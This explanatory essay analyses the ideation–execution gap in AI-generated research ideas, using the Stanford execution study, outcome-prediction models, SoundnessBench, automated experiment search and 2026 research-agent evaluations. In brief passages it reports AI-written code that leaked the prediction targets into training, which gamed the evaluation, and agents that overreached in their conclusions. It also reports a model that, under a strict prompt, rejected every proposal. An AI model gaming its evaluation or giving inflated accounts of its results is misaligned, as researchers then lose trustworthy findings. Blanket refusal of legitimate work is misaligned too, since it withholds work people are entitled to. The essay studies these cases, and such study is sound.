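Which column applies depends on which set the 24 executed ideas came from, and a mixture would give a result in between. Their average scores are closer to those of the hand-picked set, which is only weak evidence that they came from it. For example, they averaged 5.38 overall, compared with 5.32 for the hand-picked ideas and 4.83 for the ranker's.

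After the correction, the AI ideas' scores still fall further than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The extra fall in effectiveness shrinks by about two-fifths, while the extra fall in novelty hardly changes. The novelty result therefore depends least on which ideas people happened to carry out, although in the original analysis it had the smallest extra fall and the weakest statistical evidence of the four measures.

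The effectiveness result looks less secure than its p-value of 0.003 suggests. The corrected figure is the sum of the AI ideas' lead in expected effectiveness across the full 2024 sets and the human ideas' lead after execution. Neither lead is significant when each idea counts once. Their sum could still be significant, but the correction comes with no significance test, and a proper one would need each idea's scores, not just the averages.

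The correction may also be too large, because it treats the executed AI ideas' high starting scores as pure luck. If some of those ideas really were better than the rest, the true figure lies between the reported and corrected ones.

Luck may not be the only reason for the high starting scores either. The 24 ideas averaged 0.43 points higher on expected effectiveness than the hand-picked set, while the average of a random draw from that set would usually be within about 0.3 points of the set's own. For the ranker's picks, the difference was 0.52 points and the usual range is just under 0.4. The executors' choice of topics or the dropouts may have skewed the sample toward higher-scoring ideas.

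Thane argues that the human ideas were weak too, partly because researchers had little reason to give away their best ones to a study. Their low starting point can also help explain why the human scores didn't fall, though not why the AI scores did. The human ideas started at 4.83 for effectiveness, already close to 5, the score for mixed results. If most prompting projects end in mixed results, whoever thought of them, the group with the higher initial scores will fall further.

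A second panel could have separated these effects by scoring the same 43 proposals again before anyone carried them out. Any drop in scores at that point would have been regression to the mean, and any further drop after execution would have come from the projects themselves.

### Why the first scores predicted so little

How much of a high starting score was luck depends on how well ideation scores predicted execution scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Si and colleagues found these correlations:

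| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Such low figures don't have to mean that experts know nothing about which ideas will work. Noise in either set of scores pulls a correlation towards zero. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

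Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, or the share of variation in each set that reflects real differences between ideas instead of noise. If, for illustration, the reliability were 0.3 for the proposals and 0.6 for the projects, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.21.

Most of the noise probably came from the first round, where reviewers barely agreed with each other. Reviewers seem to have agreed much more once they had results to look at. According to an online summary of the conference version of Si and colleagues' study, reviewer consistency was 84.3% for effectiveness after execution, compared with 56.1% for the 2024 proposals. The execution scores have a different source of noise, since only one person carried out each idea and someone else might have got a different result.

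The correlation of −0.32 for excitement about AI ideas has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.64 to 0.09 (p ≈ 0.13), so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship or none at all. It is also the most extreme of eight correlations, and the most extreme of eight noisy estimates will often look meaningful by chance.

For the effectiveness of AI ideas, the interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54. The study found no sign that ideation scores helped identify the best ideas, but it was too small to rule out that the scores were moderately useful.

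The weak correlations also affect how to read the gap itself, because subtracting a noisy ideation score carries the AI ideas' high starting scores into the result. A common alternative is to compare the execution scores of AI and human ideas that had similar ideation scores. Since ideation scores predicted execution scores so weakly, this comparison would probably give a difference close to the unadjusted difference in execution scores, which was about 0.66 points for effectiveness and not significant in the per-idea test.

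The gap measures whether reviewers overrated the AI proposals more than the human ones, and there is fairly strong evidence that they did in this sample. The alternative method tests whether an AI idea will do worse than a human idea that looked equally good on paper. It may well do worse, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

There could also be a few excellent AI ideas despite the low average, a possibility Thane considers the best case for the model. If one idea in twenty were outstanding, a poor average would matter much less. Of the 96 reviews of finished AI projects, Thane counts three that gave an 8 for novelty, one that gave an 8 for excitement and three that gave a 7 overall, the score for a paper that a major conference would accept. But each of these scores comes from a single review and may reflect one unusually enthusiastic reviewer.

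## What the gap means for automating AI research

An automated research system can write far more proposals than it can test, so it has to choose among them. If it picks the ones that read best, it will probably test many weak ideas, because ideation scores hardly predicted how the Stanford projects turned out.

A standard formula gives a rough sense of what better selection would be worth:

average gain from selection = r × i

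Here r is the correlation between the score a system selects on and the eventual result, and i depends on how selective the system is. The gain is measured in standard deviations of the results across ideas. For a system that keeps the top 10 of 200 ideas, i is about 2 if the scores follow a bell curve. In the Stanford study, r was 0.17 for the effectiveness of AI ideas, so the ten chosen ideas would beat the average idea by only about a third of a standard deviation. A correlation of 0.5 would roughly triple that gain.

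Researchers have tried to address the gap by training models to predict an idea's results from its written description, and by automating experiments so that a system can test many ideas and learn from the results.

### Predicting which ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of two ideas would do better on a given set of tests. They took pairs of competing methods with known results from conference papers and had a language model describe each method without its results.

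In Wen and colleagues' system, a search agent first found related papers published before June 2024, summarized them in full and discarded the irrelevant ones. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, then picked the likely winner. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The system judged each pair twice, once in each order, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong.

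The system was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%, so most of the system's skill came from learning from the results of past comparisons.

For a human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs in natural language processing, with five people on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best person on each topic raised the human score to 60.0%, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues chose those people after seeing who had done best. The system's lead of seven pairs over the majority vote is encouraging, but it could be partly luck, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair.

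The test closest to the Stanford question used 35 projects from the execution study, about half of them based on AI ideas. Wen and colleagues compared each new idea with its baseline and dropped two ties. The system picked the winner in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the true accuracy could be no better than chance or as good as on the large test set.

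They also don't report how often the new ideas beat their baselines. If the baselines won about two-thirds of the time, always choosing the baseline would have been just as accurate. Even reliable predictions of whether an idea will beat its baseline would not show which of 200 ideas a system should try first.

Small models can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) that scored 67.5% on Wen's test set. But its explanations were often superficial, and it sometimes favoured an idea for being "more recent" when neither description gave a date. Mule and colleagues say they have not yet done enough experiments to show how much such a model would help in choosing ideas to test.

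A more modest use of prediction is to screen out badly designed experiments. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions with the results removed. The models judged whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its idea. On average, they approved 74.0% of the proposals whose original papers had received low soundness scores from reviewers.

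A stricter prompt instructed the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. This cut wrongful approvals to 19.9%, but it also cut the share of sound proposals that the models accepted from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, rejecting 72.2% of the weak proposals and accepting 66.4% of the sound ones.

The original reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their soundness scores, so Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The models do detect glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues put severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler faults are harder to detect, and a sound experiment can still show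 that an idea doesn't work.

### Learning from automated experiments

The Stanford group's own next step was to automate the testing. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built an automated executor, software that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the result. It works in three stages:

1. The implementer gives a language model the idea and the existing code, and asks for ten versions of the necessary changes. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model sees the error log and can revise it up to twice. The first version that fits goes forward.
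2. The scheduler finds free GPUs, the processors on which researchers train models, and assigns the job to them.
3. The worker runs the experiment and uploads the results. If the code crashes, the idea gets no valid result.

Si and colleagues used the executor on two problems. The pre-training task was to train a small language model from scratch, as quickly as possible, until it predicted unseen text to a set standard. The post-training task was to improve an existing model's mathematical reasoning within a fixed training time. Its baseline was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

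They then connected the executor to a search loop:

1. A language model proposes a batch of 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training, and the executor runs them.
2. For half of the next batch, the model sees earlier ideas that beat the baseline and writes variants that combine their strengths.
3. For the other half, it sees a random sample of earlier ideas and has to propose something completely different.
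4. The executor runs the new batch and the loop repeats, with a growing share of variants in later rounds.

Within ten rounds, the search had beaten both baselines:

| Task | Baseline | Best from search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training accuracy (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training time (lower is better) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human post-training result is the best student entry in a Stanford graduate course with the same limit on training time. The human pre-training result is the record on a public leaderboard as of December 2025, and it is about nine times faster than the best recipe from the search.

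The search succeeded because it could discard the failures and build on the few successes, not because the typical idea was good. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas into changes to settings and changes to the algorithm. For all three models tested, the algorithmic ideas that ran performed worse than the baseline on average, on both tasks. With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, the search also clearly beat generating the same number of ideas without feedback, so the gain did not come from the number of attempts alone.

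Tuning contributed a lot to the best post-training result. In the second round after the initial batch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler version of GRPO worked better on this task, and it then reached 69.4% accuracy by adjusting the settings. The search used the same validation problems to select ideas and to measure accuracy, so the figure would probably drop somewhat on new problems. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off.

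Automated execution has its own sources of error. When Sonnet 4.5 coded its own post-training ideas, 84% ran successfully, but only 42% did when GPT-5 coded the same ideas. Some ideas therefore failed because of the model that coded them. During early development, some code changes also gave the trained model access to the words it was supposed to predict, so Si and colleagues had to lock down the evaluation.

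### Why the average idea improved but the best did not

The search left the language model unchanged. In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. The reward for each idea was its result from the executor, or zero if it failed to run.

On the post-training task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. The averages are below the baseline accuracy of 0.480 partly because they include rewards of zero.

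For example, suppose one strategy always proposes the same safe change, which reaches 50% accuracy. Another proposes ten ambitious changes, of which nine crash and one reaches 70%. The average reward is 0.50 for the safe strategy and 0.07 for the ambitious one. Training on the average therefore favours the safe strategy, even though a researcher who needs one good method would prefer the ambitious one.

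Something similar happened in the pre-training task. At the start, 51 of 128 ideas were one of two simple tricks: replacing one standard normalization layer with another, or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 were one of these two. The model also wrote much less reasoning before each idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning had crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so training seems to have discouraged them.

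This worsened language models' existing tendency to repeat themselves when generating ideas. Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the model its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear gains.

The experiments show that feedback from results can help a system find better methods for problems with a clear numerical goal. Whether the methods are new was not established, and several closely resembled papers from the previous three months. Si and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements carry over to larger models or other data. The comparison with people was not randomized. No human ideas went through the same executor, and the students and leaderboard competitors worked under different conditions from the search.

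Newer agents have come closer to human performance on such tasks. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported results from a related pre-training competition, which counts training steps instead of minutes. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the record. None of the agents' runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

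### Research agents in 2026

Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked at research without such a ready-made path to improvement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *IdeaTaste*, besides comparing the topics of AI proposals and human papers, had reviewers rate a sample of both. All three differ from the Stanford execution study in important ways:

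| Study | Who had the ideas | Who carried them out | Comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford execution study | An AI agent and human researchers | Human researchers, assigned at random | AI ideas against human ideas | Reviewers not told the source |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An AI agent, on a human question | The same agent | The standard of a leading conference | The original papers' authors, who knew the source |
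| Owen and Bye | AI agents | The same agents | One successful human method | Measured performance |
| *IdeaTaste* | Language models | Nobody | Papers published in 2026 | Reviewers not told the source |

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions: how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for GPUs. They debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

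The original authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had found the agents' starting hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

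More criticism did not help. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also note that the AI reviewers may not have been good judges. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

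A promising start followed by a poor paper resembles the ideation–execution gap, but the cause may be the agent's poor execution. In the Stanford study, people carried out the AI ideas, so bad AI execution could not explain the results. Here the agent both proposed the hypotheses and tested them, and a better researcher might have got more out of them. A second run on the tabular question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems. The study covered only two questions, and the judges had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

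The Epoch AI test avoids subjective review by measuring performance. It compared agents with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human method that trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. The tested models had not seen the paper that introduced the method. The best agent achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. But this is a much harder comparison than the Stanford one, because Owen and Bye set the agents against a human idea already known to work, while the Stanford study used ordinary human ideas, many of which turned out to be mediocre.

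The review in *IdeaTaste* has the same problem. Eleven people with peer-review experience rated 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026, and each document received two reviews. The AI proposals averaged 50.4 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers averaged 70.7. The presentation scores differed by only about four points.

These reviewers expected the AI ideas to do worse than the human ones, whereas the 2024 reviewers had expected them to do slightly better. Reviewers haven't necessarily become better at spotting weak ideas, because this group also judged 86% of the AI proposals to be AI-generated and may have marked them down for that. They also saw each document's abstract, and a finished paper's abstract often mentions its results. Most of the six models were small or cheap. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show whether the reviewers were right.

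In mathematics, a program can quickly check every step of a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language such as Lean. No comparable program can check whether an AI research agent's experiment answered the question or whether the answer will hold for larger models.

None of these 2026 papers mentions a repeat of the Stanford execution study with newer models, so it is unknown whether the scores of those models' ideas would still fall more than those of human ideas once carried out. Cost may be one reason, since paying 43 executors at the Stanford rates would come to about $115,000, not counting computing or reviewing.
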